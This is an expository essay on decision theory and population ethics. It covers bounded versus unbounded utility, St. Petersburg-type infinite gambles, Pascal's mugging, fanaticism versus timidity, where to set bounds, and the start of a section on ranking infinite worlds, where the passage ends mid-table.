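An even milder principle also fails. Surely, if a prospect is made up entirely of gambles that are each exactly as good as 0, the whole prospect is as good as 0. But suppose the outcomes are +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair +1 with −2, +4 with −8 and so on, every pair cancels, so the prospect is as good as 0. If we instead leave +1 on its own and pair −2 with +4, −8 with +16 and so on, there is a 50% chance of +1 and everything else cancels, so the same prospect is better than 0.

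Someone whose goal counts only good lives escapes these two-sided cases, but she still faces the earlier proof.

### Axioms, tickets and bets

The conflict between unbounded utility and rules for infinite gambles is decades old. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a set of axioms about preference. One axiom implies that a gamble's value must lie between the values of its best and worst possible outcomes. Savage did not realize at the time that his axioms require utility to be bounded. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) credits that discovery to Savage himself and Peter Fishburn, who published it in 1970.

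Goodsell's comparison of the plain St. Petersburg game with a version that pays one extra unit shows why. The plain game is better than any single prize in the other version, since every prize is finite. By Savage's axiom, the plain game should then be at least as good as the other version, but the version with the extra unit is obviously better.

Russell and Isaacs show how such preferences can cost someone money. Their character Lin values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same odds. The trip to make the swap costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won,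 so staying at home was certain to leave her better off.

A more far-sighted Lin would not make the trip, but she would sometimes pay to avoid learning her ticket's result. Suppose the stranger will visit her, tell her the result, and then offer his unplayed ticket in exchange for hers and $100. She knows she would accept whatever the result was. Before the visit, she considers that swap worse than losing $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the visit.

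Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if she would prefer B to A after learning any possible answer to some question, she should prefer B now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Savage accepted the principle for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for his version, such as avoiding sure losses and not paying to stay ignorant, support theirs equally. They add that questions with no finite list of answers are ordinary, since nobody looking out of a window has a finite list of everything that might be outside.

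Some philosophers reply that a person at two times is like two players in a game, who can each act rationally yet do badly together. That could excuse Lin, but it would also excuse people who break Savage's finite version, so it gives no reason to treat infinite gambles differently.

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though an agent with unbounded utility finds each one attractive. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, describes their structure. The version below uses illustrative payoffs in utility, which again depend on when a fair coin first lands heads.

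| Bet | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| All bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected utility of 1. The second, for example, has a quarter chance of winning 12 and a half chance of losing 4. But she always loses her winnings on the next bet, so if she accepts them all, she loses 1 for certain.

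This is less damaging than Lin's story. The bettor is sure to lose only if she accepts all of the infinitely many bets, and accepting just the first hundred gives her an expected gain of 100. Every stopping point is worse in expectation than a later one, so she has no best plan, and it is hard to blame her for not choosing one. Lin had only a few options, and one of them was plainly better than what she did. McGee conceded that mortals never face infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that.

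### What happens to unanimity

The observer who overruled 100 unanimous people had a bounded function, so the case seemed to favour the plain sum. Goodsell shows that the plain sum has a similar problem once infinitely many people might exist. He considers a principle he calls Anteriority, under which two prospects are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of every level of welfare in both.

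An example shows how it fails. Possible people are sorted into groups, with 2 people in group 1, 4 in group 2, 8 in group 3 and so on. Under prospect X, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, everyone in group n gets a happy life and nobody else exists. A person in group n therefore has a 1/2ⁿ chance of living.

Under prospect Y, if it takes n tosses, a second coin selects half of group n + 1 to live. That is also 2ⁿ people, and each member of group n + 1 has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of living, the same as under X. This leaves out the two people in the first group, so a third coin decides whether they both live, which gives each a 50% chance. Everyone now has the same chance of living under X and Y. But half the time Y produces two more happy people than X, and otherwise it produces the same number.

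If happy lives make the world better, then Y is better than X, so Anteriority is false. Harsanyi's unanimity condition is stronger than Anteriority, so that condition is also false in full generality. Goodsell concludes that people should be careful about using such principles to argue for unbounded utility. He makes the same complaint about Parfit's objection about the ancient Egyptians, which he thinks would establish Anteriority if it worked.

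Someone with linear utility can still accept unanimity for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Her argument against the observer with the bounded function still works, because the shared toss had only two outcomes. But she can no longer claim that unanimity holds without exception, and Goodsell cites Russell's remark that restricted versions of the principle have much less immediate appeal.

### Admitting only finite expectations

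The simplest way to keep an unbounded function is to restrict the gambles it applies to. Wakker extends Savage's theory to unbounded utility by requiring that a gamble's expected utility change arbitrarily little when its extreme payoffs are cut off at a high enough level. A gamble whose utilities follow a bell curve meets this requirement, although it has no largest utility. The St. Petersburg game fails it, because the payoffs above any cutoff still contribute an infinite amount to the expected utility.

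*Utility need not be bounded* also modifies Savage's axioms, but is less strict about the St. Petersburg game. It admits the game as a gamble of lesser status with infinite utility, and excludes only similar games whose prizes alternate in sign.

Under Wakker's solution, her preferences are no longer complete, because some pairs of prospects are unranked. He considers this a small loss because he finds completeness the most questionable axiom and knows of no sensible way to rank all the prospects that remain. But if every option open to her carries even a tiny chance of a St. Petersburg game, none of them has a finite expectation, and she cannot use the theory to choose among them.

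She can recover some of these comparisons with a method the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008, which subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in each state of the world and takes the expectation of the difference. If both games use the same coin tosses, the St. Petersburg game with an extra unit is worth exactly 1 more than the plain version in every state. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* develops this idea into an extension of expected utility theory. The extension still doesn't rank Lin's two tickets, because the difference between two separate St. Petersburg games has no expectation.

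Restricting the prospects also creates an odd boundary. The restriction allows a guaranteed gain of 2 units, 4 units, 8 units, or any larger power of 2, but it excludes the St. Petersburg game, which uses coin flips to choose among those gains. It allows any finite mixture of allowed prospects but excludes some infinite ones. This blocks the proofs above, which all rely on infinite mixtures. However, she then needs a reason other than avoiding the contradiction to refuse to consider a lottery when she can evaluate every prize in it.

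### Making vast outcomes improbable

One such reason would be that infinite expectations never arise in reality. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the prizes don't need to be guaranteed. Even if the player is more doubtful that larger prizes will be paid, the expectation is still infinite if her confidence falls slowly enough as the prizes grow.

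Suppose she thinks there is a 1/n chance that the bank will honour a prize of 2ⁿ, and that otherwise it will pay nothing. The expected payoff is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is still infinite. If the chance is 1/n², the sum is only about 1.64. But this rule sets the chance by the number of tosses, so Menger's method of making the prizes grow faster makes the expected payoff infinite again. To keep it finite in every game, her trust has to fall faster than the prize grows.

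The same condition applies to worlds. For example, if each planet adds 1 to utility and the chance of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ, utility is unbounded but its expected value is 2, so she can maximize expected utility in the usual way.

Probabilities that fall so fast are hard to justify. A common proposal gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, but a few symbols can describe an enormous number. Going from 10¹⁰ to 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ adds only one exponent, yet it increases the number by a far larger factor than any reasonable penalty for the extra symbols would reduce the probability. In 2007 Peter de Blanc proved a general result about agents who give some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits their evidence. If their utility function is computable and those probabilities don't shrink faster than every computable rate, their expected utilities are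 well defined only when the utility function is bounded.

She could penalize universes for their size instead of the length of their description, but that would make her very stubborn. If her expected number of good lives is finite, learning something she thought had a one-in-a-thousand chance can multiply that expectation by at most a thousand. No evidence with a positive probability can make a finite expectation infinite. So she must be certain in advance that no discovery will convince her of a theory on which the expected size of the universe is infinite.

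### When the gamble is the universe itself

An agent with a universe-wide goal can face an infinite gamble without being offered one, because she is already uncertain how many good lives there are. Whether her expected number of good lives is finite depends on how quickly her probability falls as she goes from at least a million lives to at least ten million, and so on. If each tenfold step eventually divides the probability by twenty, each step adds about half as much to the expected number as the one before, and the total is finite. If each step divides the probability by only five, the amount added about doubles each time, and the total is infinite.

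Nobody has much evidence about the largest possibilities, so it is hard to know whether their probabilities fall fast or slowly. Even a small chance that they fall slowly is enough to make her expectation infinite. Suppose she is nearly sure that they fall fast, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a theory on which they fall slowly. A millionth of infinity is still infinite, so her expectation is too. To avoid this, she has to give such theories zero probability, which requires the same advance certainty that made the size penalty hard to justify.

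Someone with linear utility can reply that most of what exists is the same whatever she does. She can subtract it state by state, as Colyvan suggests, and consider only what her choice adds, so the size of the distant universe no longer affects her decision. This works if there is a limit to how much her choice can change, or at least if the expected change is finite.

Neither is certain, because she may be unable to name a limit on how long a civilization could last or how large a region it could settle. Correlated decisions make the problem worse if a larger universe contains proportionally more agents who decide as she does, and she counts what they all do together. The stakes then grow with the size of the universe, and she cannot subtract that size.

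Someone with a logarithmic function is safer. Her expected utility depends roughly on the expected number of digits in the amount of good, which can be finite even when the expected amount is not. In the case where each tenfold increase in the amount is a fifth as likely as the one before, the expected number of digits is small. Her expected utility fails to be finite only if her uncertainty about the number of digits is extremely wide, as it may be if she takes every computable hypothesis seriously.

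So these gambles are relevant to real decisions. The argument from the size of the universe shows that a person with unbounded utility needs to be surprisingly confident about cosmology, or about the limits of her influence, before she can use her theory to make any decision. It does not prove that anyone's expectations are infinite.

### Rejecting dominance for infinite gambles

Goodsell prefers to give up the Countable Sure Thing Principle and keep unbounded utility and complete preferences. His theory retains stochastic dominance and Savage's finite version of the principle, and he proves that the theory is consistent. He also presents it in *Decision theory unbound* (2024), where he aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

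In his main example of what she has to accept, one St. Petersburg game starts with the first toss of a coin, and a second ignores that toss and starts with the next one. Both games offer the same prizes with the same chances, so they are equally good.

Now suppose she is about to learn the result of every toss except the first. If the second game pays 8, the first pays 2 or 16 with equal chances, for an average of 9. In general, if the second game pays 2ⁿ, the first pays an average of 2ⁿ + 1. Whatever she learns, the first game will look better by one unit. On Goodsell's theory, she should be indifferent now, even though she knows she will soon prefer the first game.

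This is strange, but the reasoning mistakenly assumes that infinitely many one-unit advantages must add up to an overall advantage, even when both games already have infinite expectations. Every comparison after the news is still correct. Russell and Isaacs would answer that the same news leads Lin to Long Beach and back. Anyone who accepts Goodsell's theory must accept that rational people can foresee their own regret.

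In 2009, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead gave up the claim that prospects with the same outcomes and probabilities are equally good. A third game shows why someone might do this. It is the first game with heads and tails swapped on the first toss. If the second game pays S, one of the other two pays 2 and the other pays 2S, for a total of 2 + 2S. So a person who gives up two copies of the second game in return for the first and third always gains exactly 2 units. Yet all three games offer the same prizes with the same chances, so if that made them equally good, she would seem to have exchanged equals for equals.

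Goodsell thinks we shouldn't deny that the two options are equally good. For someone who cares about the universe, denying this would mean that two options can differ in value even though they give every possible universe the same probability. It seems better to say that swapping equally good prospects isn't always neutral when their expectations are infinite.

His theory implies that she should maximize expected utility when there are finitely many outcomes, but it doesn't imply this when there are infinitely many, even if the expectation is finite. The natural argument for extending this to infinitely many outcomes uses the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which he has rejected.

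### Bounding the function

A bounded function avoids all these difficulties. With x/(x+100), the St. Petersburg game has an expected utility of about 0.062, equal to that of a certain 6.6 units. Menger's game, whose prizes make expected logarithmic utility infinite, is worth about 57 units. If utility has both an upper and a lower bound, every expectation is finite and doesn't depend on the order of the sum, even when some outcomes are bad. The Countable Sure Thing Principle holds, so Lin stays at home.

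Russell and Isaacs nevertheless think that rationality doesn't require a bound. Their own condition, Limitedness, rules out an endless sequence of prospects that are each at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. It allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. For example, someone might always prefer a higher chance of visiting the aquarium, and use her chance of visiting the park only to break ties. No real-valued utility function represents her preferences, but she never runs into Lin's problem, because a probability can't double forever.

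This does not help someone who wants to value galaxies of good lives linearly, or even logarithmically. She can always describe a universe more than twice as good as the last one, so she also violates Limitedness.

But she can't use the arguments against unbounded functions to decide where to put a bound. A function that flattens at a hundred units of good passes every test in this section, and so does one that stays almost exactly linear up to 10¹⁰⁰ galaxies.

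## Setting a bound and counting its costs

Unbounded utility functions lead to contradictions only when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Many people want a bound for a simpler reason, which applies even to gambles with two outcomes and a finite amount of good.

### Long shots with finite stakes

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values happy days linearly and without limit, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magical powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over.

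Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He was thinking of an artificial agent that calculates such probabilities instead of dismissing them. Unless the probabilities of vast outcomes canceled exactly, tiny differences between them would determine nearly everything the agent did, even if it never met a mugger.

Bounding his utility can protect Pascal from the mugger. Suppose his utility is x/(x+k), where x is the number of happy days, starting from zero. One day is then worth 1/(k+1). Since utility never exceeds 1 and he gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering, no promise can be worth more than 10⁻¹⁶. He therefore keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises, provided k is below about 10¹⁶ days, or 400 billion happy lifetimes of seventy years. If he cares about the whole universe, however, the B happy days elsewhere also count, and he is safe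 only if B + k is below about 10¹⁶. B alone would exceed that limit if the rest of the universe contained four times as many lives as humanity has had so far, all of them happy and seventy years long.

Pascal's linear goal commits him to fanaticism, the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite good is better than the smaller good for certain. Every unbounded utility function implies this, since some prize always has enough utility to make up for the low probability. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the same problem for a whole civilization with a choice between a common-sense utopia and a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

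### Ten thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that refusing long shots also has a drawback. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

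| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, but after 10,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. In Beckstead and Thomas's version she makes 50,000 trades, which leaves her less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving.

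She can respond in three ways. She can accept every trade and agree that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. She can refuse some trade no matter how large the prize, which they call timidity. Or she can reject transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first. If she prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can sell the first ticket back to her for a fee and start again.

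The argument also works with factors other than 0.999. Whatever counts as a slight decrease in probability, a finite number of such decreases leads from certainty to any chance above zero. If a large enough prize can always make up for a slight decrease, transitivity commits her to accepting the long shot.

Someone who maximizes expected utility must be timid if her utility is bounded. Suppose the bound is 1 and she has a utility of 0.9995 for certain. A prize with probability 0.999 has an expected utility below 0.999, however large it is, so she refuses it. If x years give her a utility of x/(x+100), she reaches 0.9995 at 199,900 years. In the devil's sequence she stops even sooner, after five trades, when she has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years and an expected utility of 0.994016. She refuses the sixth trade because even an unlimited prize would give her an expected utility of only 0.994015.

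Diminishing returns without a bound don't have this effect. With a utility of log(1+x), she would lose interest after about a thousand trades, but the devil could tempt her to continue by making the prizes grow faster, so she is still reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas look for ways to be timid without bounding utility. One is to apply caution to probabilities instead of prizes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak does in risk-weighted expected utility theory. For example, an agent who squares the probability of winning treats a chance of one in a million as one in a trillion. But if her utility is unbounded, some prize is still large enough to make her take the gamble.

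Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But any outcome becomes improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless exact ways those years could go, each with a minute probability. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by having the agent ignore only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This still has a strange result: if a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives falls just below the cutoff, it is no better than a very slightly larger chance of creating one life.

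### What a timid agent has to accept

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to answer one possible defense of timidity, that when the prize is already enormous, even a slight decrease in its probability is a serious loss. The raffle starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we improve the winning ticket so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After a thousand steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody.

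If her utility is x/(x+10), where x is the number of lives saved, the first raffle is worth 0.09901 and the last is worth only 0.099. So she must reject at least one step, although every step looks like an improvement. She first refuses at the sixth step, because it would lower the smaller number from 995 to 994, even though it would raise the larger number from 100 million to a billion.

The problem also arises at even odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ more years of happy life would bring someone's utility close to the bound. One fair coin toss gives her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas compare this with a second toss, which gives her 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She may prefer the first toss, because the extra second matters more to her than the extra years. She could raise the bound until 10¹⁰ years no longer came close to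 it, but the same choice would then arise with larger numbers.

A bounded utility function limits what an agent will risk for a vast prize, but it also leads her to take some long shots, because she concentrates on unlikely states in which little good exists. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, people in a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged them. Suppose u = x/(x+1), where x is the total units of good, and there is a 0.1% chance that the records are false. The total so far is 10,000 units if the records are true and only 10 if they are false. One policy adds 1 unit if the records are true, and another adds 0.01 units if they are false. The second policy has about eight times the expected utility of the first, although its benefit is a hundred times smaller and it almost certainly does nothing.

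### The arguments for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are bad enough that we should accept gambles with tiny chances of enormous value. His main example is a choice between two $2,000 donations. One buys bednets that will certainly prevent one death. The other funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic should fund it even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

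Wilkinson answers the objection that this is absurd by arguing that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many patients consider an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the case against very long shots, but many people would also refuse to risk a common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of a future twenty times as large. We deal with one in ten chances all the time, so we can't dismiss that refusal as a mistake about small probabilities.

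He also objects that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure differently at different scales or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. With the utility function x/(x+100), a 10% chance of 20 units is better than 1 unit for certain (an expected utility of 0.017 against 0.010). If we multiply both prizes by 100, the certain option is better (0.5 against 0.095). Diminishing returns alone don't force this switch, since with a square-root utility function the ranking of such pairs is the same at every scale. But a person with a bound can readily explain the switch, because 100 units take her halfway to the bound and 1 unit takes her only about 1% of the way.

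His other two objections concern remote events. One is that her choices depend on how much good there was in places such as ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme version. Suppose one option has a tiny chance of creating some lives, and another has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second is clearly better. Now suppose another galaxy, which neither option affects, will contain as many lives as the first option could create, but only in the states where the second option would succeed. The first option now gives a slightly higher chance that there will be any lives, while the second gives a chance of vastly more. If the lives in the other galaxy already bring her close to the bound, she chooses the first.

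Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds the case striking but doubts the principle behind it. If enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another, a rule that always lets her ignore whatever her choice leaves unchanged contradicts stochastic dominance when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. She could limit the rule to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which implies fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance and the same assumption. But Russell asks why distant galaxies should be irrelevant to finite gambles and relevant to infinite ones.

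Wilkinson's remaining objection concerns an agent who rejects fanaticism but ignores any background whose size she knows. While she is unsure what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, stochastic dominance may require her to prefer a risky option to a safe one. Yet she knows that after years of research into the valley, she would not prefer the risky option, whatever the research showed. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational.

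This complaint relies on the principle that a person should not reject a verdict she knows she would reach after learning more. Russell points out that this principle also counts against fanaticism. Lin would make a trip to swap St. Petersburg tickets and then always refuse the swap. She violates a closely related principle because her utility is unbounded. The complaint also does not apply to someone with the function x/(x+100), because her verdict after the research would depend on what she learned.

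Russell proves from weaker premises that an agent who ignores known backgrounds, obeys Savage's rule for finitely many possibilities and accepts a few further conditions must be a fanatic about gains or about losses. The exponential utility function has no lower bound, so an agent who uses it will give up any finite good to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough loss.

An agent who wants to avoid both kinds of fanaticism can use a bounded function of the total good, which makes distant good relevant to her choices. Or she can use the sum of two bounded functions, one for what happens nearby and one for everything else. She can then ignore distant events, but distant gains can no longer make up for every nearby loss. Suppose each function is x/(x+1), where x is the amount of good, and the rest of the universe holds 100 units of good. Losing the only unit nearby lowers her utility by 0.5, while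 further good elsewhere can add at most 0.01.

Russell concludes that every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. Fanaticism used to have the advantage of following from a few simple principles, but its defenders must now restrict those principles, while some bounded theories are compatible with the simple versions.

Fanaticism also has a drawback when prizes can be infinite. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast finite prize is better than some certain good, then the same chance of an infinite prize is better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If they were fanatics, they would devote nearly all their resources to looking for it instead of building a utopia, and would continue until they were certain it was impossible. Someone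 with bounded utility would stop once the chance of success became small enough.

### How high the bound should be

The 0.001% gamble constrains the height of the bound surprisingly little. Let one common-sense utopia count as 1 unit, and let her utility from x units be u = x/(x+k), so that k utopias take her halfway to the bound. If nothing else exists, she prefers one certain utopia to any gamble with a chance of success below 1/(k+1), however large the prize.

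| Utopias needed to get halfway to the bound | Chance below which no prize is worth risking one utopia |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 999 | 0.1% |
| 99,999 | 0.001% |

So she can refuse the gamble and still believe that the best possible universe is about 100,000 times as good as the utopia. To refuse a 10% chance of a future twenty times the size of the utopia, she needs a much lower bound, with k below 18.

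If the universe already contains B utopias' worth of good, the smallest chance she will consider is 1/(B+k+1), so lowering k barely raises that threshold when B is large. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for a low bound among difference-making goals, which leave B out, although these goals have their own conflict with stochastic dominance.

It is hard to justify any particular k. She could choose one that fits her reactions to gambles like those in the table, but most people form these reactions without considering how much good exists elsewhere. If learning about other galaxies wouldn't change her reactions, a bounded function of the universal total does not describe them.

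She might instead look for a limit in the goods themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually lose its appeal. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this and find a limit even less plausible for other goods. Williams's argument would limit the value of extra years for one person, but it gives no reason to count a new person's first happy year for less because many others have had one.

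Variety is a better reason to set a bound. If a second copy of a life adds no value, and only finitely many kinds of life are worth living, then value reaches its maximum once the universe contains them all. But that maximum may be extremely high, and it depends on where one draws the line between kinds.

She could also set the bound at the most good that all reachable resources could produce. But this confuses what people can achieve with what would be good if it existed. If astronomers found that civilization could reach twice as many galaxies, the bound would double and her attitude to gambles would change, even though the value of a life had not changed.

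So she probably has to use her own judgment to set the number, and she may only be able to give a wide range. She needs at least a 9% chance of success before she will risk the utopia if k is 10, but only 0.1% if k is 1,000. Saying that value is bounded therefore leaves most of these choices open unless one also gives a rough figure for the bound.

### Whether there is a bound below

When bad can outweigh good, she also has to decide whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas think a lower bound is even harder to defend than an upper one, because another year of misery does not seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

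Moorhouse and MacAskill describe what an agent near such a bound would do. Suppose she counts good and bad separately, so that x units of good add 1−exp(−x/2) to utility and x units of bad subtract the same amount. In a world with 20 units of bad and no good, utility is −0.99995, so any further bad can lower it by at most 0.00005. Adding a thousandth of a unit of good raises it by 0.0005. She will therefore accept any amount of further suffering in return for that thousandth of a unit.

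If she instead applies the function to the net total, she won't make that trade, but she will gamble recklessly. Suppose one outcome of a gamble adds enough good to bring the total from −20 to 0, and the other adds unlimited suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that she could accept this gamble at even odds. With the function above, she would accept it with only a one in twenty thousand chance of the good outcome.

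Removing the lower bound avoids both results, but it makes her extremely fearful of bad futures. Suppose her utility is still 1−exp(−x/2) when the total x is above zero, but falls by half a unit for each unit below zero. She would then prefer extinction, which has utility 0, to a 99% chance of a future almost as good as possible and a 1% chance of a total below −198. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that views with an upper bound and no lower bound may generally favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

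She could place the lower bound much further from zero than the upper one. Any ordinary amount of suffering would then count almost in full, and small chances of the worst outcomes would not determine all her choices. But the strange trades would reappear once things were bad enough. A goal that ignores bad lives would avoid this problem, but it would make her indifferent to how much misery there is.

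### Adding goods and bads before or after applying the function

The last design choice is whether to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the function, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation, or to apply it to each separately and then subtract. Their example compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. With u = 1−exp(−x/2), the results are:

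| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, no bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | u(9) = 0.989 | u(5) = 0.918 |
| Separate | u(10) − u(1) = 0.600 | u(5) = 0.918 |

Joint treatment favours the larger future, while separate treatment favours the one without any bad. The tenth unit of good adds very little under either method. But under separate treatment, the first unit of bad lowers utility by 0.393, because the curve for bad is steepest at the start.

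Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, under joint treatment, a tiny change can greatly change a universe's score. A universe might contain a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness that exactly offset each other, plus one common-sense utopia around a single star. If the utopia is worth 5 units, this universe scores 0.918, close to the best possible. Without the utopia, it scores 0, the same as extinction. It seems absurd that one solar system among two million galaxies could make so much difference.

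Under a linear function, the galaxies also cancel out, and the whole universe is worth exactly one utopia. This is less jarring because one utopia is almost nothing compared with the total value possible. With a low bound, a universe worth one utopia has most of the value possible, even if half of it is misery.

Treating goods and bads separately avoids this, but it gives small amounts of bad a lot of weight. Suppose the same utopia is halfway to the upper bound and the function for bads has the same shape. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilization that fills every star system within reach and devotes one star system's worth of resources to bad things. The goods contribute almost 1 and the bads subtract at least 0.5, so the future achieves less than half the achievable value.

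The problem gets worse as a civilization grows. Suppose that every 100 units of good come with 1 unit of bad, and utility is again based on 1−exp(−x/2).

| Good | Bad | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.944 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

With separate treatment, this civilization is best at about 9 units of good. At 1,000 units it is barely better than extinction, although life in it is as good on average as when it was small. If bads have no lower bound and each unit subtracts half a unit of utility, the value in the last row falls to −4. Even so, Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate treatment without a meaningful lower bound may be the least implausible kind of bounded view.

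For a universe-wide goal, treating good and bad separately also makes the exchange rate between them depend on how much of each the universe already contains. Suppose she applies x/(x+k) to each, and the universe already contains far more than k units of both. If it contains ten times as much good as bad, one more unit of bad matters about as much as a hundred more units of good, because each curve flattens with the square of the amount already there. If it contains ten times as much bad as good, the ratio is reversed, so she would create ninety units of bad to gain one unit of good. Treating them jointly keeps the rate at one to one whatever the universe contains.

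## Ranking outcomes when the universe is infinite

The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff, but every prize is finite. In an infinite universe, by contrast, a single outcome can contain infinitely many good lives. Bounded utility keeps every expectation finite, but it doesn't specify how to compare two outcomes that each contain infinite good.

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) describes a world with infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, each of at least some minimum size. The good and the bad each add up to infinity. In the usual arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite amount changes nothing, so preventing a famine leaves the world with the same totals as causing one. Anyone whose goal is a sum over the whole universe then has no reason to prefer either act, which Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

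If she values good linearly and thinks there is even a 1% chance that the universe is infinite, every option open to her has infinite expected amounts of both good and bad.

Local goals avoid this problem. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* discusses someone who plans to go jogging and learns that infinitely many people exactly like her will jog and infinitely many will not. Her plan concerns only herself, so the news gives her no reason to stay at home. But if there are infinitely many goldfinches, someone who wants as many goldfinches as possible gets no closer to her goal by donating to a bird charity.

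### Why a bound does not help

Suppose her utility is x/(x+100), where x is the total good in the universe. As x grows, utility approaches 1, so a universe with infinite good and no bad has a utility of 1 whether or not she prevents the famine. Now suppose there is infinite bad as well. If she subtracts the bad from the good before applying the function, the total is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. If she applies the function to each separately and then subtracts, she gets 1 − 1 = 0 whatever she does.

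She does better than the linear agent if she thinks the universe might be finite. Suppose she gives a 99% chance to infinite good with no bad, and a 1% chance to a universe with only 300 units of good. Adding 100 units raises her expected utility from 0.9975 to 0.998, because the addition makes a difference in the finite case. Bostrom considers making it a rule of the theory that if nothing she does matters in an infinite world, she should do what would be best if the world were finite.

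That is a strange reason to prevent a famine, because she would be acting entirely on a hypothesis she considers 99% likely to be false, and would stop caring about the famine if she became certain it was false.

### Happy people at every second place

Comparing two outcomes place by place looks more promising than comparing their totals. In a simple model, the universe is an endless row of numbered places with one person at each. A happy life is worth 1 and a neutral life 0.

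| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| World B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
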